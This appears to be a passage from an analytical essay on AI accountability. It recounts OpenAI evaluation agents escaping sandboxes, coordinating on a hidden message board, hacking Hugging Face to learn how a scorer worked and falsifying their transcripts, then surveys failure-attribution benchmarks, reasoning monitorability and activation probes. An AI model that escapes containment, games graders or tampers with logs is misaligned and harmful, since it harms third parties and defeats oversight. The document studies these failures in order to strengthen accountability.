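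*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Marius Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test their statements about monitoring. It separates several claims that companies tend to combine, including that monitors cover every place where agents work inside the company, that they would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. OpenAI's published figures mostly concern the first two. A company could monitor all its traffic with a model that catches only a fifth of the problems, or have an excellent monitor that was not running where the agents misbehaved, as happened in July.

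Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report that two outside testers, from METR and Redwood Research, found gaps in the monitoring as it stood on 21 July. The testers had three weeks of deep access, during which they could read OpenAI's code and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. Their 61-page report went to OpenAI's research and security staff, and the public got a shorter account. Like one of Bovens's forums, they could question the company and publish a judgement, but they worked there with OpenAI's permission and could not make it change anything.

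## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and who answered for it

The outside testers who examined OpenAI's monitoring needed the company's permission. The Hugging Face break-in had a victim outside OpenAI and has led to a lawsuit by California and questions from the European Commission, neither of which requires OpenAI's permission.

### How the agents got out

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can hack. Each agent receives software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

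The sandboxes failed to stop the agents from communicating with one another or reaching the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages, and then a way onto the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and they combined these with previously unknown security flaws to get into the company's systems. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do any of this. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

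### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI ran these evaluations without its chain-of-thought monitors or the model that reviews risky commands in its coding product. But its ordinary security monitoring raised alarms before the break-in.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed |
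| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym run | Staff investigated a security alert, found the message board and decided that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service, after taking administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Got back onto the internet and started a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI raised an alarm |
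| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on the 13th |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert arrived, and staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
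| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

OpenAI's systems were recording the agents' actions and reasoning during the attack, but Hugging Face was the first to recognise that a break-in had happened. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July with a question whose answer was in OpenAI's own transcripts. The two companies linked the agents to the break-in three days later, when OpenAI found credentials among the agents' stored files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

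Some press accounts give a different sequence of events. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. That can't be right, because OpenAI made its public statement only eight days after the attack ended.

OpenAI's security team got an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced it to the right evaluation and found the message board, but on-call staff let the run continue. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI emphasizes the missing chain-of-thought monitors. Better monitoring would have produced another alert, but that would have helped only if someone had responded to it differently.

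Hugging Face had weaknesses too, although AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack. The attack began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face promises in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that serious alerts will now reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that they did not always do so before.

### METR's investigation

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days in July and August. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators had the roughly 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

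At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they noted the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied transcripts for the vast majority of agents that had used the board. The extra visits changed the report substantially, and it would have been much weaker if the investigation had ended after the first two days.

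The investigators could not use the unreleased research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred even its own researchers from using it. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the same task on that model with one condition changed, which is one of the better ways to find out why an agent acted as it did.

The agreed scope restricted the investigation more. It covered seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Six questions were about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. Although the investigators could describe the agents' conduct in detail, they could not judge OpenAI's conduct, including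 its decision of 27 June, which fell within the period but was not covered by any of the questions.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They state that OpenAI made no other cuts that mattered to their conclusions, except those marked in the text. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings. Still, an evaluator that needs a company's goodwill for its next investigation is in a weaker position than one with a right of access.

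### What the agents did, and why

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. Some refused, including one that called other agents' activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

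OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were looking for a way to fool an automated scorer. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred from it that a scorer would check how they got each flag. Records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face might show how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

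Wijk and colleagues write only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning about the scorer. This caution is appropriate because much of the evidence is the agents' own chain of thought. That is still better evidence than the confession of Lemkin's agent, since the agents wrote it before and during their actions, when nobody had accused them of anything. They also tried to disguise their actions in the transcripts but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which makes the reasoning more believable. Their behaviour fits this motive too, because agents that already had the flags had little reason to steal them.

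The seven hundred agents may have had different motives. In a shorter post with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026) calls the scorer the most common reason for joining and lists others, including finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining credentials that other agents could use. Some agents tended to help their "peers". The finding about motive therefore describes a general pattern and can't establish why any one agent joined.

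### What the transcripts left uncertain

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so many looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain false entries of this kind. All the entries the investigators found were small, easily recognised tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". More skilful falsification would be harder to find, and the investigators' automated search missed some cases they found by other means.

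The harness can record an agent's actions accurately only as long as the agent cannot interfere with the software that carries them out. This weakens the common assumption that the actions recorded in a trace are reliable and only the stated reasoning is doubtful.

OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering the company observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, which came from OpenAI. The company may have meant different logs or a different kind of tampering. METR and Redwood Research did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their work, so the two accounts appeared the same day with the discrepancy unexplained.

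Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and together they covered a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board. They gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the system to delete messages, but Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that any important messages disappeared. They do not know why many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July.

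GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI model that read most of the transcripts for the investigators, had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI reviewer check the case, it suggested that the first reviewer might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

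### OpenAI's explanation and Hugging Face's

Hugging Face explained more than OpenAI in the first month. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared what the two had published by late July. Hugging Face's report ran to 23 pages. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August.

That account is detailed and often unflattering. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that early signs should have led to a faster response. Without this admission, the public would probably not know about the decision of 27 June. But OpenAI doesn't explain that decision, or why the team that saw agents using a message board in May did not get the activity stopped. On these points OpenAI has described its conduct but not given the justification that Bovens would require. In his blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem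 Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly found a "distinct lack of self-reflection" about decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had detected and responded to the early signs. Its internal safety group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee the changes, but both are part of the organisation they oversee.

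Hugging Face was in a much stronger position than most affected third parties. It had its own logs and security staff, as well as a public voice, and it had hired outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It was also accountable to its own users, whom it apologised to and advised to replace their access tokens.

Other affected parties were less visible. The agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. They also stored files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". A small business in that position might have no useful logs and would depend on OpenAI to tell it what had happened.

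### California and the European Commission

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The case is at an early stage, and the allegation has not been proven in court.

OpenAI might respond as it did in its August account, where it attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, unusually persistent agents and messages between them, and stresses that the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about. This is a reasonable argument that OpenAI could not have predicted the route into Hugging Face, but a weaker one that it could not have predicted a break-in of some kind. In negligence cases, American courts generally ask whether the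 type of harm was foreseeable, not its exact course. OpenAI's timeline shows that agents had reached the internet in May and had taken control of an internal service before the July tests resumed.

The lawsuit could also produce evidence METR had no right to see. In American civil cases, each side can normally question witnesses under oath and demand relevant documents from the other, which here could include internal messages about the decision of 27 June.

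The European Commission is at an earlier stage. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed that its agents had also escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

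Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. Much of the OpenAI case fits this argument. The agents were in an internal evaluation, and most ran on a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. But some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, and the agents damaged another company's live systems. If the exemption covered the whole episode, the public would be least protected when companies test models with their safeguards off. That is a good reason for lawmakers to narrow the exemption, though it doesn't settle what the current text means.

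### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

A separate episode had already raised doubts about what OpenAI chose to disclose. On 4 September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that agents had left about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received around 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting misaligned behaviour.

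On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment, including which examples to report and what each report should include. Deciding what to report is a matter of judgement. OpenAI describes its first six reports as covering "unexpected or concerning" behaviour from the previous six months. In these cases, according to Wheatley, agents invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hid mistakes from the people supervising them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides what to disclose.

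Voluntary disclosure has real advantages. OpenAI can report behaviour that harmed nobody, which no victim would discover and no court would examine, and other developers can learn from it. It can also publish sooner than a lawsuit would force it to. Harsh reactions to a frank report could make companies less willing to write another. Wijk and colleagues had this risk in mind when they drafted their report, and they praise OpenAI for giving them access while its own investigation was still under way.

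Readers outside the company cannot tell whether the six reports cover all the serious cases from six months or only a small selection. Outsiders published first in the two episodes where agents left traces on other people's systems. Hugging Face had logs of the intrusion, and the wiki had its edit history. Most misbehaviour inside a company leaves no outside record, so readers have to trust both the company's monitoring and its choice of what to publish.

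METR has proposed a partial remedy. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do the investigating, but they should at least review the results. If outsiders could inspect the full log, they could check whether the published cases were representative. Companies would still control their logs, so this would work best with a legal duty to keep them and a penalty for omitting incidents.

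### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside investigators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three people it dismissed had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had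 discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including details of unreleased models, and it would probably admit fewer evaluators if staff shared these without permission. But the dismissals could discourage cooperation even if OpenAI's account is accurate. METR's investigators relied on OpenAI researchers to explain how the company had assembled the transcripts, and those conversations helped them find out what was missing from the first batch. An employee who is unsure which answers are allowed will probably say less. If the company and the evaluator agreed in advance on clear written rules for what staff may discuss, those rules would protect the company's secrets and make it safer for employees to answer questions.

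## Experiments on reading agent records

METR's investigators had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, but they could not establish why any one agent had joined it. Most agent failures are more ordinary, such as a wrong answer or broken software. Since 2025 researchers have used failures like these to test whether a reader can use a complete trace to find what went wrong, a task they call failure attribution. People mark the step that caused the failure in a run, and the researchers check how often an AI model picks the same step.

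### The decisive error

A failed run often contains several mistakes, some of them harmless. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has more than one such mistake, the earliest is counted as the decisive error.

Their formal version covers runs in which several agents take turns. Let τ be the run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. Keep everything before step t, replace the mistake with a correct action, and let the later steps change accordingly. Call the corrected run τ′. Then:

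Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise.

The decisive errors are all the pairs of agent i and step t for which Δ is 1. The answer is the pair with the smallest t.

In an invented example, a school uses three agents to book coaches to take 112 pupils on a trip. Each coach seats 50, so the school needs three coaches, but the agents book two.

| Step | What happens | Mistake? | Result if only this step is corrected |
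|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner asks the file agent for the pupil list | No | – |
| 2 | The file agent opens last year's list and reports 96 pupils | Yes | Three coaches |
| 3 | The web agent finds a firm with 50-seat coaches but copies its phone number wrongly | Yes | Two coaches |
| 4 | The planner divides 96 by 50 and rounds up to two | No | – |
| 5 | The planner books two coaches online without checking the trip form, which says 112 | Yes | Three coaches |

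The errors at steps 2 and 5 are both decisive, so the answer is the earlier one, made by the file agent at step 2. Zhang and colleagues call such an agent "failure-responsible", but only in the causal sense.

The answer depends on what counts as a mistake. If the planner made one by not saying which year's list it needed, the decisive error moves to step 1 and a different agent. The earliest error may also not be the most important one. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a run in which people marked an early step where the agents lacked information but could still have finished the task. A content filter later cut off the coordinating agent, which did more to decide the outcome. The school might likewise care most about step 5, because a check there would catch a wrong number from any source.

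### Two benchmarks from 2025

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer questions that required research on the web or in files. Software had assembled the team in 126 of the runs, none of which had more than ten steps. The other 58 came from a team that people had designed, and some exceeded 100 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

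The figures that Ren and colleagues cite, 53.5 per cent for naming the agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the step, come from the Who&When benchmark. They were obtained with different methods, because GPT-4o was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once and best at naming the step when it read one step at a time. The 14.2 per cent is an average over short and long runs, and it is barely better than chance, since random guessing would have found the step in about 19 per cent of the short runs and 4 per cent of the long ones. Naming the agent is easier because an agent usually acts several times. A model can therefore pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains.

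The methods were more useful across many runs. All of them correctly identified which agent in the human-designed team made the most decisive errors. A developer could use that to choose which agent to improve, but it wouldn't help a person with a complaint about one run.

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) gave models a different task, which was to find every error in a trace and name its type. Four people with software debugging experience found 841 errors in 148 traces, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right for 18 per cent of errors in research tasks and 5 per cent in software tasks, or 11 per cent overall. The software traces were too long for three of the eight models to process. About 42 per cent of the errors were bad formatting or ignored instructions, and many of those did little harm. TRAIL therefore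 mainly tests thoroughness, and a poor score doesn't show that a model would miss an important error.

### How far the gap has closed

Three papers include new results on these benchmarks. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests existing methods with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares many kinds of detector, including eleven AI models. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a new way of prompting strong models.

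| Test | Best result in 2025 | Best result in 2026 | Source of the 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, exact step, all runs | 14.2% | 36.4% | *LongRCA Bench* |
| Who&When, exact step, short runs only | 25.5% | 45.2% | Zhao and colleagues |
| TRAIL, place and type of error | 11% | 20.7% | Raj and colleagues |

The scores have roughly doubled, though the comparison is imprecise because the papers set up their tests differently. The models still fail more often than they succeed. These models all date from the summer of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

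Decisive errors are harder to find in longer records. *LongRCA Bench* introduces 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps, in which half of the decisive errors came at least 48 steps before the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip read a nightly hotel price as the price for two nights. A later check corrected a mistake in the food budget but left the hotel cost unchanged. The best method found the exact step where the decisive error occurred in 24.1 per cent of runs. It collects suspicious steps from across the record, then checks whether the error was already in the instructions each agent had received. With a stronger model, Kimi K3, it reached 31.5 per cent on a sample of 200 runs.

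People also disagree about these runs. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3 per cent of the time, and in 38.1 per cent of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then reviewed the disagreements to settle the final labels, so a model's answer may be reasonable even when it contradicts the label. Agreement depends on the kind of work. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement of 0.91 for customer-service runs and 0.67 for long coding runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A service agent usually has a written policy to follow, which makes its mistakes easier to locate.

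Raj and colleagues argue that models do badly on long records because they settle on a plausible explanation before reading enough. Telling Claude Opus 4.8 to challenge its own answer and look for evidence it had not yet read raised its score on 50 very long records from 0.471 to 0.608, where 1 is perfect. Asking it only to reconsider raised the score to 0.479. On the short Who&When runs, the instruction to challenge its answer and look for unread evidence lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437. GPT-5.5 had already read nearly everything, so the repeated challenges mostly led it to abandon correct answers. An investigator who uses a model to read a record should therefore ask which parts it has not examined, rather than whether it is sure, which could make the answer worse.

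All these tests use runs already known to have failed. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether detectors could tell failed runs from successful ones. On their measure, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best detector scored 0.850 on finished coding runs but only 0.665 on finished customer-service runs. While runs were still in progress, the best average scores were 0.818 for coding and 0.645 for customer service. Service failures like the refused refund may be hard to spot even in a complete trace, although people agree well on the cause once they know a run failed.

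### Shortcuts in the tests

Some much higher scores are weak evidence of an ability to find real failures. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of Who&When Pro inserted one error into a successful run and kept the altered run only if it failed. The labels are reliable because the makers know which change caused the failure.

The inserted errors are easy to recognise, however. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately. It could not check a step against the rest of the run, for example to see whether an agent had found the book it said it was about to put away. In runs of an agent that plays text games, the classifier still picked the faulty step every time. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, picked it 58.8 per cent of the time.

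In this agent's runs, the recorded reasoning stopped after the inserted error, which gave models another clue. Small models trained on the labels learned to rely on it and scored at least 99.7 per cent. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps, the smallest model's score fell by about 98 points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 4.

On another benchmark, which mixes inserted and natural failures, a similar classifier tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3 per cent. On the natural failures alone, the classifier found 20 per cent and GPT-4.1 found 54.5 per cent. A company buying a tool for reading traces should therefore ask how well it finds natural failures, preferably those of the company's own agents.

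### Rerunning a failure

The definition of a decisive error concerns what would have happened if one step had been different. A reader of the trace can only estimate that. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should either rerun the agent or use a method that reruns have validated. For the school trip, this would work as follows:

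1. Restore the agents, their files and their tools to the moment just before step 2.
2. Replace last year's list with this year's and leave everything else alone.
3. Let the agents continue, and repeat this several times because their choices vary.
4. Do the same with the old list in place, and compare the results.

If the agents usually book three coaches with the new list and two with the old one, the list very probably made the difference.

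Restoring the exact situation is surprisingly hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed script instead of an AI model to keep the test simple. When tools failed 5 per cent of the time, the restored copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states. At a failure rate of 20 per cent, they departed from it in 20. The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

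The differences didn't change the final result in any of the 24 states, and nobody has measured how much they would affect an agent run by a real model. The experiment still shows that an investigator should first check that rerunning the unchanged case reproduces the original.

Usually only the operator or developer can do this, because a rerun needs the same model, tools and data. METR could not rerun OpenAI's research model after OpenAI deactivated it. An outsider who has only the trace can suggest which step mattered but cannot test the suggestion.

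### Averages and severity levels

A company with thousands of runs also has to choose which traces to open, and average scores are a poor guide. Suppose a shop's agent correctly handles 95 per cent of 900 simple refund requests but only 15 per cent of 100 complicated ones. Its overall accuracy is 87 per cent, even though it fails most customers with complicated requests. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* that averages mostly reflect frequent, easy cases, while serious failures tend to occur in rare, hard ones.

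They propose ranking each finding by its consequences, with four levels adapted from an American military safety standard.

| Level | Consequence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The whole process is unreliable | Stop automated processing and alert people at once |
| L2, critical | Results are materially wrong, or the system missed something significant | A person reviews the case before anyone relies on the result |
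| L3, marginal | Results are worse but usable | People check a sample from time to time |
| L4, negligible | Almost none | Software deals with it, or it waits |

Boston and colleagues tested this on an early-stage system for auditing company accounts. They ran it 220 times on invented documents and planted one error in each of 100 runs. The monitors produced 10,453 findings. Fixed rules ranked these, sending 10,210 to automatic tracking and 243 to people. But 220 of the 243 came from a fault in the test setup, which counted hidden files created by Mac computers as missing documents. Without the ranking, people would have had to find the other 23 among more than 10,000 findings.

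The ranking also made a serious problem look minor. The audit system treated every document as an invoice, which produced about 46 findings per run, all at L3. This fault and another basic one made the runs with planted errors look the same as the clean runs. An audit system that can't detect errors in the accounts fits the description of L2 or even L1. Boston and colleagues conclude that a company should fix such faults first, but they based this on the pattern across runs, because the severity level of each finding suggested a lower priority. A monitoring system should therefore group repeated findings and rank the underlying fault as well as each occurrence.

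### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Finding the step that mattered still leaves open why the agent took it. The chain of thought often contains an explanation. It is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer or action. Researchers can't check this just by reading it, so they use hints:

1. They give a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B.
2. They ask again, but add a hint that the answer is C, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
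3. If the model now answers C, the hint probably made the difference.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

When Anthropic ran such experiments in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In the other cases, a reader would have found an argument for C with no sign that the hint had prompted it. Both models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but the experiments show that a sensible explanation can leave out the real reason.

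The results may also be too pessimistic about agents. A model can follow a hint without writing anything about it, but an agent on a long task often has to work out its plan in text before acting. OpenAI therefore studies monitorability, which is how well a monitor can use an agent's reasoning to predict something about the agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The reasoning can be incomplete and still be useful for this. In 2025, OpenAI found that a monitor caught much more cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI later published tests for tracking monitorability across models.

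### Grading the reasoning in training

A developer that can read a model's reasoning may want to penalise bad thoughts during training, which could make the reasoning less informative. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a model gains one point for passing a test and loses one if a monitor detects a plan to cheat in its reasoning.

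| What the model does | Average points for passing | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats after writing "I'll fake the result" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheats after writing "I'll finish the task" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Works honestly and passes three times in ten | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

These numbers are invented to illustrate the problem. The penalty stops the model from cheating openly, but the model still scores highest by cheating and giving an innocent explanation. This can happen without any intention to deceive. OpenAI has shown in experiments that such training can lead a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning while it continues to misbehave.

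For this reason, OpenAI has a policy against grading the chain of thought directly during reinforcement learning. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally broken this policy. Using a new automated check, it found that some training runs had graded the reasoning of models it had already released: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear drop in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

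That is mildly reassuring, since a small amount of accidental grading evidently did not ruin the reasoning. But OpenAI noticed the mistake only after releasing these models, and outsiders could not have discovered it. How far anyone can trust the reasoning in a trace depends partly on how the developer trained the model, which the trace does not show.

### Full reasoning and summaries

Users often can't read the full reasoning. By mid-2025, OpenAI and Google were giving users of their reasoning models only a summary. Anthropic had shown the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in full but switched to summaries for most users with its Claude 4 models. DeepSeek showed the full text, and anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own machines can keep all of its reasoning. The AI Agent Index showed that what users see also depends on the product.

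When Xu and Gao removed the reasoning from the text-game runs, three AI models became 42 to 46 percentage points worse at finding the faulty step. The loss would probably be smaller elsewhere, because the errors in these runs showed up mainly in the reasoning. Raj and colleagues caution that many of their own traces come from models that hide their reasoning, so the real cause of a failure may lie in a part of the run that only the developer can see.

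A summary preserves some of this evidence, but the reader has to trust whoever or whatever wrote it. In the coat case, "checked the returns policy and declined the refund" would accurately summarize the agent's reasoning but leave out the 14-day limit, the one detail that leads to the mistake.

Developers have commercial reasons for hiding the full text of a model's reasoning, since competitors could use it to train their own models. Hiding it may also help safety, because a company that shows raw reasoning to customers has an incentive to train the model to make that reasoning polite and presentable, which could make it less useful for monitoring. A reasonable compromise would be to show users a summary, store the original, and let an independent investigator read it when somebody disputes an action. The developer would then be under less commercial pressure to polish the reasoning, but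 would not be its only reader.

### Activation probes as evidence

Probes might supply evidence that a model's text leaves out. To build one, researchers collect examples of two kinds, such as moments just before an agent took a harmful action and moments just before a harmless one. For each example they record the model's activations as a list of numbers, h. Training then finds a set of weights, w, and a constant, b, that separate the two groups. For a new case, the probe computes

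score = σ(w · h + b),

where w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

Probes on two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, predicted how risky an agent's next tool call was with about 90 per cent accuracy. But the text before a risky call often mentions passwords or permissions, so a probe may partly detect those words, and a monitor that read the text might have done as well. A fair test would count the cases that a probe catches and a good reader of the text misses. Probes can also be less reliable in new situations. In work on models that deliberately underperform, the UK's AI Security Institute found that probes which had done well at first did worse on larger models and harder tasks.

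OpenAI can check a probe's score against what its agent did, but a court might have little more than the score. Suppose a customer accuses a company's agent of deceiving her, and the company replies that its deception probe gave the conversation a score of only 0.08. To judge that score, the court would need to know which examples the company used to define deception, how often the probe is wrong on similar conversations, and whether the company tested the probe on the same version of the model. The customer's expert could not repeat the measurement without access to the model and the full context, and no one could repeat it if the company had retired the model and kept only the score.

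Even a reliable score shows only that a certain pattern was present in the model's activations, perhaps because the customer had written the word "fraud". To show that the pattern influenced the agent, researchers would have to change the activations, rerun the model and see whether its behaviour changed. That is possible in a laboratory, but it requires even more access than an ordinary rerun.

### Evidence for what happened, which step mattered and why

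A good trace can usually show what the agent did, provided the agent could not tamper with it. It is less useful for establishing what happened as a result. The school's trace would show a booking for two coaches, but only the trip form and the number of pupils waiting outside would show that two were too few.

Deciding which step mattered takes judgement, and for long runs neither people nor models do it consistently. A model's answer is a good starting point, but it should not settle a dispute about a single run. When much depends on the answer, the operator should rerun the case and publish how closely the unchanged rerun matched the original run. Investigators should list every decisive error they find. If the school's report named only step 2, the file agent would get the blame, and nobody would ask why the planner could book coaches without checking the trip form.

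The evidence is weakest on why the model acted as it did. Its stated reasoning can suggest an explanation, and a rerun can show that one input made a difference, but no current method reliably gives the full reason for a single action. The school would have to explain why last year's list was still in the folder, just as the shop would have to explain the old returns policy.

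## Tracing an agent to the person who runs it

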